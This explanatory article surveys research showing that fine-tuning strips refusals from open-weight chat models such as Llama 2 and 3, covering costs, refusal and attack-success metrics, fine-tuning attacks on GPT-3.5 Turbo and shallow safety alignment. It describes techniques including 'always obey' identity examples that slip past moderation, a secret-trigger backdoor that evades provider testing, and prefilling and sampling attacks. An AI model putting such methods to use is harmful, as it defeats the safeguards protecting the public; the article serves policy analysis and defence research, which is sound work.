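# Removing safety training from open chat models by fine-tuning, and what it shows for misuse policy

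## Open weights, safety training and fine-tuning

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen series and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Developers usually train the chat versions to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud and other harms. Since 2023, researchers have shown on several of these models that a little further training stops the refusals. Their results became a main piece of evidence in arguments that open release raises the risk of misuse, especially biological misuse, and prompted a search for safeguards that survive modification.

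### Weights and tokens

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Large models have billions of weights, which store everything the model has learned, including its tendency to refuse some requests.

The network works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens for the models Meta released that year, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 128,000 for their successors. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network produces refusals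 in the same way as any other text, with weights that make those tokens probable after the request.

Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. With a closed model, users send text to the company's servers, often through an application programming interface (API), and never receive the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes intermediate arrangements, in a range from models that no outsider can access to models with public weights, data and code. Most so-called open-source models are not fully open, because their developers publish the weights but keep the training data and code private.

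### From base model to chat model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The developer feeds the network text and adjusts its weights to raise the probability it gives each next token. Pretraining Llama 2 used 2 trillion tokens, and the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, took about 1.7 million processor-hours. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a question, the model may produce more questions instead of an answer, as if it were completing an exam paper.

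Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the base model to imitate them, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. In the last step, the chat model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the chat model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

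Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For these raters, training on a few tens of thousands of prompts made the model more useful than a hundredfold increase in size did. This helps developers, but it also gives reason to suspect that someone else could change the model's behaviour again with a few thousand examples.

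Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests. In one supervised fine-tuning example from Touvron and colleagues, the user asks for a brutal, sweary "roast" of themselves and the response is a polite refusal. RLHF then rewards safe outputs over unsafe ones. Some developers use another AI model alongside people to judge the outputs.

A chat model that refuses to explain a procedure may still hold the explanation in its weights, or may never have had it, and the refusal looks the same in both cases. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers have trouble removing it afterwards.

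### What the developer gives up on release

A company that runs a closed model can add other defences, such as screening requests and responses with separate classifiers, watching for patterns of abuse and closing accounts. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that in 2026 Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards.

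A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, so the developer receives no record of requests. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but it is a separate program, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial for the user to disable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer cannot trace a particular act of misuse to its source. This admission is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

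The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it, and a person who wants the old behaviour has good reason to keep the old file. Recalling a model is harder still. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million monthly downloads by Casper and colleagues' count. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a stored or reposted copy.

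In some respects, closed models differ from open ones only in degree. The provider of a closed model sees requests and responses but may know little about what customers do with them. Some providers also let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study that removed a closed model's protections this way. The provider of that model can still shut off the service.

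### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, each a prompt with a desired response. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make each token of the response more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, so fine-tuning a model with 175 billion parameters produces another 175 billion numbers to store. Training also needs far more memory than running the model, because the software stores and updates statistics for each weight it adjusts.

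Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. In a given layer the network multiplies a list of incoming numbers, x, by a matrix of weights, W, to get a list of outgoing numbers, h. LoRA freezes W and adds a second path beside it:

h = Wx + BAx

Training changes only A and B, which are two thin matrices. Suppose x and h each have 8,192 entries, the width of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. With an add-on of rank 8, A condenses the 8,192 entries of x into 8 numbers, and B expands those into 8,192 numbers, which the layer adds to Wx. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did without the add-on.

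W has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, or about 67 million. A and B have 8 × 8,192 entries each, about 131,000 together, which is 0.2% of W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula, in which the add-on has rank × (inputs + outputs) parameters and the full matrix has inputs × outputs. For a given rank, the proportion therefore falls as matrices grow. Llama 3 70B also has matrices of 8,192 × 28,672, for which a rank-8 add-on is about 0.13% of the full size.

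LoRA limits how training can change the model. A rank-8 add-on can respond to only eight combinations of the incoming numbers, however many there are. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task requires only a few such combinations, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and, in one configuration, cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. People can share that file on its own, for others to attach to their own copy of the model, or they can add BA into W permanently, after which the altered model runs at the original speed.

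Downstream developers legitimately fine-tune open models for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used LoRA, a fine-tuning method, to all but eliminate refusals for less than $200. They also noted that Meta's Llama 2 paper describes the safety training and adversarial testing in detail but does not discuss anyone retraining the model to undo the safety training.

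### How researchers measure refusal

Researchers test whether a model refuses harmful requests by giving it a set of them and counting how many it refuses. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 instructions, including a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. Critics have found it repetitive and of poor quality. HarmBench, with 510 prompts, and JailbreakBench, with 100, are later sets meant to improve on it.

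Evaluators must then decide which responses count as refusals. The easiest method is phrase matching, in which a script looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". It misses refusals in unusual words and wrongly counts responses that apologise but then answer anyway. Human readers catch such cases but are slow. A compromise is to use a classifier or another language model as the judge, though it makes errors of its own. Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 of their modified model's responses on one test and added the refusals that phrase matching had missed.

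The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate comes from the other side: it is the share that the model answers after an attack, as scored by a judge. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, writes it as an average over N test items, each of which pairs a prompt with a forbidden behaviour:

attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ judge(response, behaviour)

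where the judge returns 1 if the response matches the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Some researchers treat the two rates as mirror images that add up to 100%. They do so only if every response that isn't a refusal counts as a success. Imagine 100 requests of which a modified model declines 10, answers 60 and meets with irrelevant rambling in the other 30. Its refusal rate is 10%. Its attack success rate is 60% with a strict judge and 90% with a judge that merely looks for refusals.

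Even a reply that counts as a success may be of little use to the person asking. Volkov warns that the attack success rate measures whether a model tries to answer, not how good the answer is, so a model that produces gibberish can score highly. The rate also counts every request equally, although the usual test sets cover everything from weapons to misinformation. A fake newspaper article claiming that smoking is harmless raises the score as much as competent advice about a pathogen would.

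Comparing figures across papers is also risky because studies measure attack success differently. Volkov counted 11 ways of calculating it in the literature, 8 of which used test sets made for the purpose. The judges ranged from people to phrase matching to GPT models with custom instructions. A 20-point gap between two studies may therefore come from a difference in judges. A drop within one study, where the same judge scores the same requests before and after the modification, is much better evidence of the modification's effect.

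### From the experiments to a policy

People who cite these experiments in favour of restricting open release are relying on more than the experiments. Written out, the argument needs five claims:

1. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals cheaply.
2. The model stays capable afterwards.
3. The model holds hazardous knowledge.
4. Access to the model gives people uplift: they do better at a harmful task with it than with the other resources they already have.
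5. Restricting the weights would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.

Assessing the misuse risk from fine-tuned open models takes several kinds of study. Fine-tuning experiments test whether refusals can be removed and how much that costs, using refusal rates or attack success rates as the measure. To see whether the model stays capable, researchers run general benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. Testing for hazardous knowledge requires specialist questions and expert graders, since a model can be willing to discuss virology and still get it wrong. Measuring uplift, the degree to which a model improves people's ability to carry out a task, requires human participants, ideally with a comparison group that has the internet but not the model. No experiment on a model can settle whether the benefits of restricting open models outweigh the drawbacks. That depends partly on marginal risk,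 the risk an open model adds beyond that from closed models and other existing sources.

All five claims have to be true, so strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then about 33%. If new experiments made it certain that refusals can be removed cheaply, that figure would rise only to 41%.

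The claim that safety training can be removed cheaply also needs qualification. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing and expertise to fine-tune and run, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But they also observe that one person's modified version can spread to many others, who then don't need to fine-tune the model themselves. Running a very large model is still expensive for each user.

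Some policy recommendations don't require evidence that current models give people uplift. Lermen and colleagues thought the models of their day had limited scope for misuse but expected later ones to be more dangerous, and they asked developers to evaluate the risks from fine-tuning before deciding whether to release a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists tests of worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities.

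People who agree on the technical facts disagree about whether to restrict open weights. Open weights let outside researchers inspect a model, let hospitals or firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and spread the technology beyond a few companies. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while granting that the risks were "real and distinct". According to CBS News, the companies argued that openness helps defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied days later that he doubted open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that fine-tuning can strip a model's guardrails with minimal computing power, but argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant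 to protect.

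## Experiments that removed refusals by fine-tuning

Most of the early evidence that anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals comes from four papers from late 2023 and a July 2024 follow-up. All five compare a chat model's general abilities and its responses to harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Their models, mainly Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now old. The section "Training safeguards to survive fine-tuning" describes a 2026 test of 21 models that covers newer ones.

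### A hundred examples or fewer

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful questions paired with answers. The models had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and the fine-tuning took about an hour on one GPU. By the researchers' count, Meta's safety training for Llama 2 had used about 100,000 examples.

The test consisted of 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware. The models answered between 0% and 25.5% of them before fine-tuning and between 98% and 99.5% afterwards. The team had kept those three subjects out of the training examples, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers. The effect also carried over to other languages, although all the examples were in English. The modified 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The original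 model already refused less consistently in those languages, answering about 19% of the questions in each, compared with none in English.

More examples added little. With 50, the same Llama 2 model answered 93% of the questions, and with 500 it answered all of them.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned chat models on as few as ten harmful examples. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5. Their main measure is the share of responses that score 5, which means carrying out the request in full. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, ten examples raised that share from 0.3% to 50%, and both 50 and 100 examples raised it to about 80%. Fine-tuning with LoRA worked as well as full fine-tuning.

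Four of the researchers checked GPT-4's judgements by scoring 400 responses themselves. When they sorted responses only into harmful and harmless, their agreement with GPT-4 was strong, at 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the full five-point scale it was 0.54. The published rates depend only on the top score, so they are less certain than they would seem from the 0.79 figure alone.

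The choice of test also affects which model appears to have lost more of its safety training, though both lost most of it on either test. The Llama 2 model trained on 100 harmful examples scored 80% on the team's own requests, judged by GPT-4, and 95.6% on AdvBench, judged by phrase matching. A version of GPT-3.5 that the team fine-tuned on the same examples scored 91.8% on the team's requests and 85% on AdvBench.

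### Larger models and blind raters

Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 for under $200 in *BadLlama*. Its refusal rate on AdvBench, measured by phrase matching, fell from 99% to 2.1%, and to zero when the model had three attempts at each request. The team gave this result little weight because 24 of AdvBench's 520 instructions are slight variations on how to build a bomb. They produced 783 requests of their own in seven categories, including weapons, cybercrime and misinformation, and paid three contractors to decide which responses were refusals.

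The contractors did not know which model had produced each response, and they disagreed in only 3% of cases, which makes this the most careful count of refusals among these experiments. The modified model followed 99.5% of requests in most categories and about 90% of requests for hate speech.

A model can also avoid a request without refusing it, by answering a slightly different, more innocent one. To catch this, one additional rater scored each response as completely unhelpful, moderately helpful or very helpful. On average, the modified model's responses scored between moderately and very helpful. These scores are more informative than a refusal count, but they reflect one person's impression of how useful each response looks.

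Lermen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on BadLlama, fine-tuned the larger 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the most capable open-weight model at its release. They spent less than $200 and used one GPU. The original model refused 744 of the 783 requests, and the modified one refused 5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the original scored 0.62 and the modified model scored 0.63. The modified model also refused only about a dozen of 103 requests for copyrighted material, a category the training examples had not covered.

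Unlike most of the others, this paper also tested a simple change to the wording of the prompt, without fine-tuning. That alone lowered the refusal rates of the unmodified Llama 2 models on AdvBench to between 35% and 55%, so their safety training was already vulnerable to much cruder attacks. Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining refusals and made special wording unnecessary.

Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) described the demonstration as "making a case against open-sourcing model weights" in *unRLHF*, a blog post about the project. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, favour open release and published their attack in the hope that developers would find better protections. The two groups got much the same result, so it is hard to attribute the finding to either group's politics.

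In 2024, Volkov also removed the refusals from Llama 3. With standard methods, this took five minutes and cost less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version. On HarmBench, the larger model's attack success rate rose from 39% to 100% for cybercrime and from 7% to 96% for chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Volkov also reports that removing the smaller model's refusals took half an hour on a free cloud service, and that the resulting add-on file is under 100 megabytes.

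### What the cost figures cover

The cost of removing refusals by fine-tuning seems to have fallen from $200 to a very small sum in under a year, but the figures don't all measure the same thing.

| Study | Model | Training examples | Reported cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight models, 7 or 13 billion parameters | 100 | 1 GPU-hour | Training time |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | OpenAI's fee |
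| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2, 13 billion | About 18,000 | Under $200 | GPU time |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2, 70 billion | About 5,000 | Under $200 | GPU rental and producing the examples |
| Volkov | Llama 3, 8 billion | The two sets above | Under $0.50 | GPU rental |
| Volkov | Llama 3, 70 billion | The two sets above | Under $2.50 | GPU rental |

Volkov reused the examples from the two earlier projects, so the later figures exclude the cost of making them. None of the figures includes the researchers' time or experience.

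Volkov describes a longer decline in the GPU time required, from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Volkov compares models with roughly equal MMLU scores, which is sensible because an attacker presumably cares about a model's ability rather than its size. Some of the decline therefore comes from smaller models catching up with larger ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, scores about as well as the first Llama did with 65 billion. The rest comes from more efficient training methods and faster software.

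The 2022 figure is weak, however, because Volkov did not find anyone removing safety training that year. The estimate starts from a Stanford project that taught a 7-billion-parameter model to follow ordinary instructions in 24 GPU-hours. Scaling that time in proportion to model size gives a little over 200 GPU-hours for 65 billion parameters. Both the project and the model date from 2023. The figure is a reasonable guess at how much GPU time a similar amount of training would have taken on a large model, but it isn't based on removing safety training. The evidence for 2023 to 2024 is better because both figures come from real attempts to remove refusals. Volkov summarized that change as a drop from tens of GPU-hours and $200 to 30 minutes at no cost.

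The drop in cost probably matters less for policy than it first appears. Gade and colleagues estimate that pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 took about $553,000 of computing, so even their $200 for fine-tuning was less than 0.04% of that. Few people capable of serious harm would be put off by $200 but not by $2.50. Volkov expected costs to fall by a further factor of two to ten in 2025, but from $2.50 that would save at most $2.25.

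### The same attack on a closed model

Qi and colleagues also attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI has never published. They used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, in which customers uploaded examples, OpenAI trained a copy of the model on its own machines, and customers used the copy through the API. Ten harmful examples raised the share of fully harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%, while the same number raised Llama 2's share only to 50%.

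OpenAI was already screening what customers uploaded, but as far as the team knew, its checks flagged none of their examples. Better screening was possible, since GPT-4 gave all 100 of the team's harmful examples the worst score when asked to judge them against the usage policy.

The team then wrote ten examples that neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged as harmful. Some gave the model a new identity as an agent that always obeys, and the others showed it carrying out harmless instructions in that role. After fine-tuning, the share of fully harmful responses rose from 0% to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and as much as 72.1% for Llama 2. The original models produced no fully harmful responses when given the same instructions to obey, so the change came from the fine-tuning. This attack was less reliable than the one with harmful examples, though. With less training, GPT-3.5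 Turbo reached only 7.3%.

Some closed models were therefore also exposed to this attack in 2023. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief based on the study, that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is nearly as risky as an open one. They advised policymakers to worry less about whether a model is open or closed and more about how people use it.

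The brief is right about the cost of removing refusals, but it claims too much when it says that customising most closed models brings "the same risks". A company can at least try to defend a model that stays on its servers. Qi and colleagues tested one defence, in which the provider mixes examples of refusals into whatever the customer uploads. Adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples cut the share of fully harmful responses from 91.8% to 23%. That is a large improvement, though still far above the original 1.8%. Customers of the service could not opt out of this defence, but someone who has downloaded the weights could leave the refusals out.

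A provider can also test each customer's model before switching it on. The team got around this by training a model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. The model gave fully harmful responses to 4.2% of ordinary test requests and to 63.3% of those with the phrase. So such tests will catch only careless customers. A determined customer who passes would still have to use the model through the provider's API, where the provider can check the responses.

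OpenAI also had the advantage that the team told it about the attacks before publishing. The team noted that OpenAI might change the service as a result, and that the same attacks might then no longer work. A provider also decides which models to offer for fine-tuning and can withhold its most capable ones. A policy comparison with closed models therefore needs to consider the specific model, and whether and on what terms its owner lets customers fine-tune it.

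### Losing safety training by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on public collections of ordinary instructions, of the kind developers use to make a model more helpful. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama 2, but both models still became less safe. With one collection, the share of fully harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. With another, it reached 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama 2. Llama 2 reached 18.8% after training on a collection of questions about images.

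This result concerns companies that want to keep a model's refusals, although people often cite it as a milder version of the deliberate attacks. A company that adapts a chatbot for schoolchildren, to use the researchers' own example, may not notice that some refusals have disappeared. Henderson and colleagues recommend warning such customers and giving them the means to restore the safety training. That could help the school a lot, but it would not stop an attacker, who wants the refusals gone and will keep trying until they are.

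Benign fine-tuning also has a smaller effect. Most harmful requests still failed to get a fully harmful response afterward. Ten harmful examples work better, so an attacker has little reason to use benign data unless they are trying to get past a provider's screening. Qi and colleagues warn that attackers could look for the benign data that most weakens the model's safety training, which no filter for harmful content would catch.

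It is harder to say how common such accidents are. Henderson and colleagues write that "most fine-tuning tends to remove the underlying safety guardrails", but the study used only three datasets, all of which teach a model to follow instructions. Training on medical notes or contracts might weaken the guardrails less, or more. The team also removed about 1,900 safety-related examples from the dataset that did the most damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo before training on it, to imitate a customer who takes no precautions, so the full dataset might have done less damage. The Llama 2 model trained on this dataset answered only 5.2% of AdvBench requests, as measured by phrase matching.

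Refusals also weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for requests in other categories, in both models and with every collection. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly, though they can't rule out a cause in the pretraining data.

Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data helped somewhat here too. Adding 500 lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but adding 1,000 did not lower it further. Customers who want the original level of safety would need to do more.

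### Willing to answer, but able?

A modified model is of little use to an attacker if the fine-tuning has also damaged its abilities, but scores on exam-style tests changed little. Yang and colleagues ran six tests, covering factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading, among other things. The average score rose slightly for four of their eight models and fell by no more than one point out of 100 for the other four. Gade and colleagues found slightly lower scores on most of their eight tests. Lermen and colleagues found small gains on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

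The other results show some signs of damage. Volkov's modified models did about as well as the originals on most tests but worse on grade-school mathematics, where the smaller one fell from 76% to 68% and the larger one from 92% to 87%. Volkov used shortened tests that estimate the full score from fewer questions, so part of the drop may be noise. But the mathematics problems were the ones that took several steps of reasoning, and losing some of that ability would matter for anyone following a long technical procedure.

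Qi and colleagues used MT-Bench, which rates a model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score dropped from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples, and to 6.62, about the level of an unmodified 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, after training on the identity-changing examples. Benign fine-tuning lowered the score nearly as much, so the losses may have come from training on lower-quality material rather than from removing refusals. On a set of legal tasks, the model trained on harmful examples did better than the original at writing freely and worse at picking an answer.

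All these tests cover ordinary subjects, so they show that the model can still reason and recall facts, but not whether its answers to harmful requests are any good. The attack success rate doesn't show this either, because it measures compliance, not correctness. An attempt to write malware can count as a success even if the code doesn't compile.

HarmBench applies a stricter standard to requests for copyrighted text, counting a request as a success only if the model reproduces the text. Volkov's modified 70-billion-parameter model scored 32% in that category, against 33% for the original, while its scores in the other six categories rose to between 91% and 100%. Reciting a text from memory is an unusual skill, so one can't infer from this result how the model would do at chemistry. But it does show how much a high score can depend on counting attempts as successes.

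The ratings of harm don't show whether the responses would work in practice either. Two annotators for Yang and colleagues rated 76% of the modified Llama 2's responses as extremely harmful, but they judged the content of the text and did not test what it described. Qi and colleagues say that assessing how realistic and practical the harms are would require experts in each field, and leave that to later work.

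### What outsiders can check

Gade and colleagues kept their modified model, training examples and method private. Lermen and colleagues also withheld the model, the examples and the exact method, though they offer the 783 requests to people who ask. Qi and colleagues released code but not their own test requests or the raw responses. Some of those responses contained what looked like working links to malicious websites. Withholding this material makes the work less useful to an attacker, but it also prevents others from repeating the experiments exactly.

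Accounts of the 13-billion-parameter experiment contain at least one discrepancy. Gade and colleagues write that they used no memory-saving methods such as LoRA, but Volkov, whose paper is presented as part of the same series, says the experiment used a variant of LoRA. Outsiders can't tell which is right without seeing the method. The discrepancy matters for the history of costs because Volkov gives cheaper methods as one reason costs fell.

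The main finding, that fine-tuning removes most refusals, holds despite these gaps. Several teams found this using different examples and different judges on models from several developers, so an error in any one paper would not change it. Yang and colleagues also described their method in enough detail for others to check it, and Qi and colleagues reported results on AdvBench as well as on their private requests, so other researchers have public figures to compare with.

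These studies strongly support the first of the five claims behind the case for restricting open weights, that people who have the weights can remove refusals cheaply. They support fairly well the claim that the model stays capable, with some doubt about reasoning over many steps. They provide little evidence about whether the models hold hazardous knowledge, and they did not measure whether anyone did better at a harmful task with a modified model than with a search engine. *BadLlama* calls the severity and scope of the harm Llama 2 could do unknown.

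A model's dangerous knowledge may depend more on its size than on the fine-tuning. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that larger Llama 3 models have more dangerous capabilities than smaller ones once their safeguards are removed. Fine-tuning gave the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 the same attack success rate, 96%, on Volkov's chemical and biological requests, so that rate doesn't reflect any such difference in capability.

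## Why refusals are easy to remove

In the 2023 experiments, a hundred harmful examples were enough to undo safety training for which Meta had used about 100,000 examples. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that this is possible because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was. They call this shallow safety alignment.

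Three of the eight researchers had worked on the 2023 attacks on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and the team reused the 330 harmful requests and the GPT-4 judge from that work. They tested the base and chat versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Google's Gemma.

### Stock openings

Chat models tend to refuse in the same few words. The chat version of Llama 2 began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests it was given, and Gemma began with "I am unable" for 96.7%.

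To test how much these openings matter, the team used base models, which have had no safety training. They wrote the first words of each response and let the model continue, which is called prefilling. Without prefilling, the base Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When its responses had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The least effective of the five openings they tried still cut it to 16.4%. For Gemma's base model, the rate of harmful responses fell from 85.4% to as little as 1.0%, lower than the 2.1% for its chat version without prefilling.

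This makes sense because base models learn to continue text, and people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to give the instructions. Once a refusal has begun, a base model will usually continue it. Safety training could therefore get very good results just by making the model likely to open with a refusal. That doesn't prove that Meta's or Google's training took this shortcut, so the team also compared the base and chat models token by token.

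### Per-token KL divergence

The comparison uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Take a harmful request x and a harmful answer y. Give both models the request and the answer's first k − 1 tokens, and have each compute its probabilities for token k. The divergence at that position is

D(k) = Σ P(v) × ln[P(v) / Q(v)]

where P(v) is the chat model's probability for token v, Q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In words, it is the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by how likely the chat model makes each token. It is zero if the models agree completely.

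Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. At the first position, the chat model gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the base model gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.20) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.80), or about 1.54. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model might give the two tokens 30% and 70% and the base model 25% and 75%, so the divergence would be about 0.006.

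Qi and colleagues took the harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused after fine-tuning. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the chat model's next-token predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of these answers than later on. After those first tokens, the two models' predictions were similar.

I would be cautious about relying on this measure alone, because a chat model differs from its base model in more than safety training. It has also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

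Qi and colleagues cite work by Bill Yuchen Lin and others, who found the same fading in ordinary conversations unrelated to safety. So the models' behavior under attack is better evidence that the safety training itself is shallow.

### A toy example

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token:

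P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Suppose a base model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.5 and, given that token, the rest of the answer a probability of 0.8, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.4. Safety training cuts the first figure to 0.001 but leaves the second unchanged, which lowers the probability of the whole answer to 0.0008. The model will look very safe in ordinary testing. But if someone supplies the first token, the probability of the rest is still 0.8. Deeper training would have lowered that figure too.

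Real models behave somewhat like this. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the chat version of Llama 2 went on to give a harmful response to 42.1% of requests. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Its safety training isn't quite as shallow as the toy model's, since many requests still didn't get a harmful response. Some of those cases may have nothing to do with safety training, though, because even the base model, with no answer tokens supplied, gave harmful responses to only 68.6% of requests.

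Shallowness also helps explain two other attacks, which don't change the model's weights. In one, the attacker searches for a string of text that makes an agreeable opening more likely. In the other, the attacker samples many responses under different settings until one doesn't start with a refusal. This second attack worked on 54.9% of the requests.

### Why training stops at the opening

Refusals are easy to remove partly because of the examples used in training. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then change their minds, so supervised fine-tuning contains no examples of recovering from a bad start. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can almost never penalise what would follow one.

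*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training changes a model most where its predictions are most wrong. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. At the start of a refusal, p may be 0.02, so 1 − p is 0.98. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal fairly well. If p is 0.95 there, the push is about one-twentieth as large. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training on refusals leaves the model's predictions at later positions close to the base model's.

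The proof's main assumption is that p gets close to 1 once the response is under way. When they measured p in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, it rose sharply after the opening but only to around 0.5, which they note is high for ordinary prose, where many different words would do. A push of 0.5 is still substantial, so the proof explains why training favours the opening better than it explains why training would neglect the rest. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly argues that training token by token weakens the learning signal at later positions, whichever of the usual methods a developer chooses.

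### Six steps of fine-tuning

At each step of fine-tuning, the software computes a gradient, the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the model's errors on some examples, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The error on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. A token with a probability of 0.8 has an error of about 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.001 has an error of about 6.9.

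Safety training makes the opening tokens of a harmful answer very improbable, so those tokens produce the largest errors and gradients when someone fine-tunes the model on harmful answers. Qi and colleagues measured both while fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 2 on the 100 harmful examples from 2023. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Over those steps, the model's probabilities changed far more for the first few tokens than for later ones.

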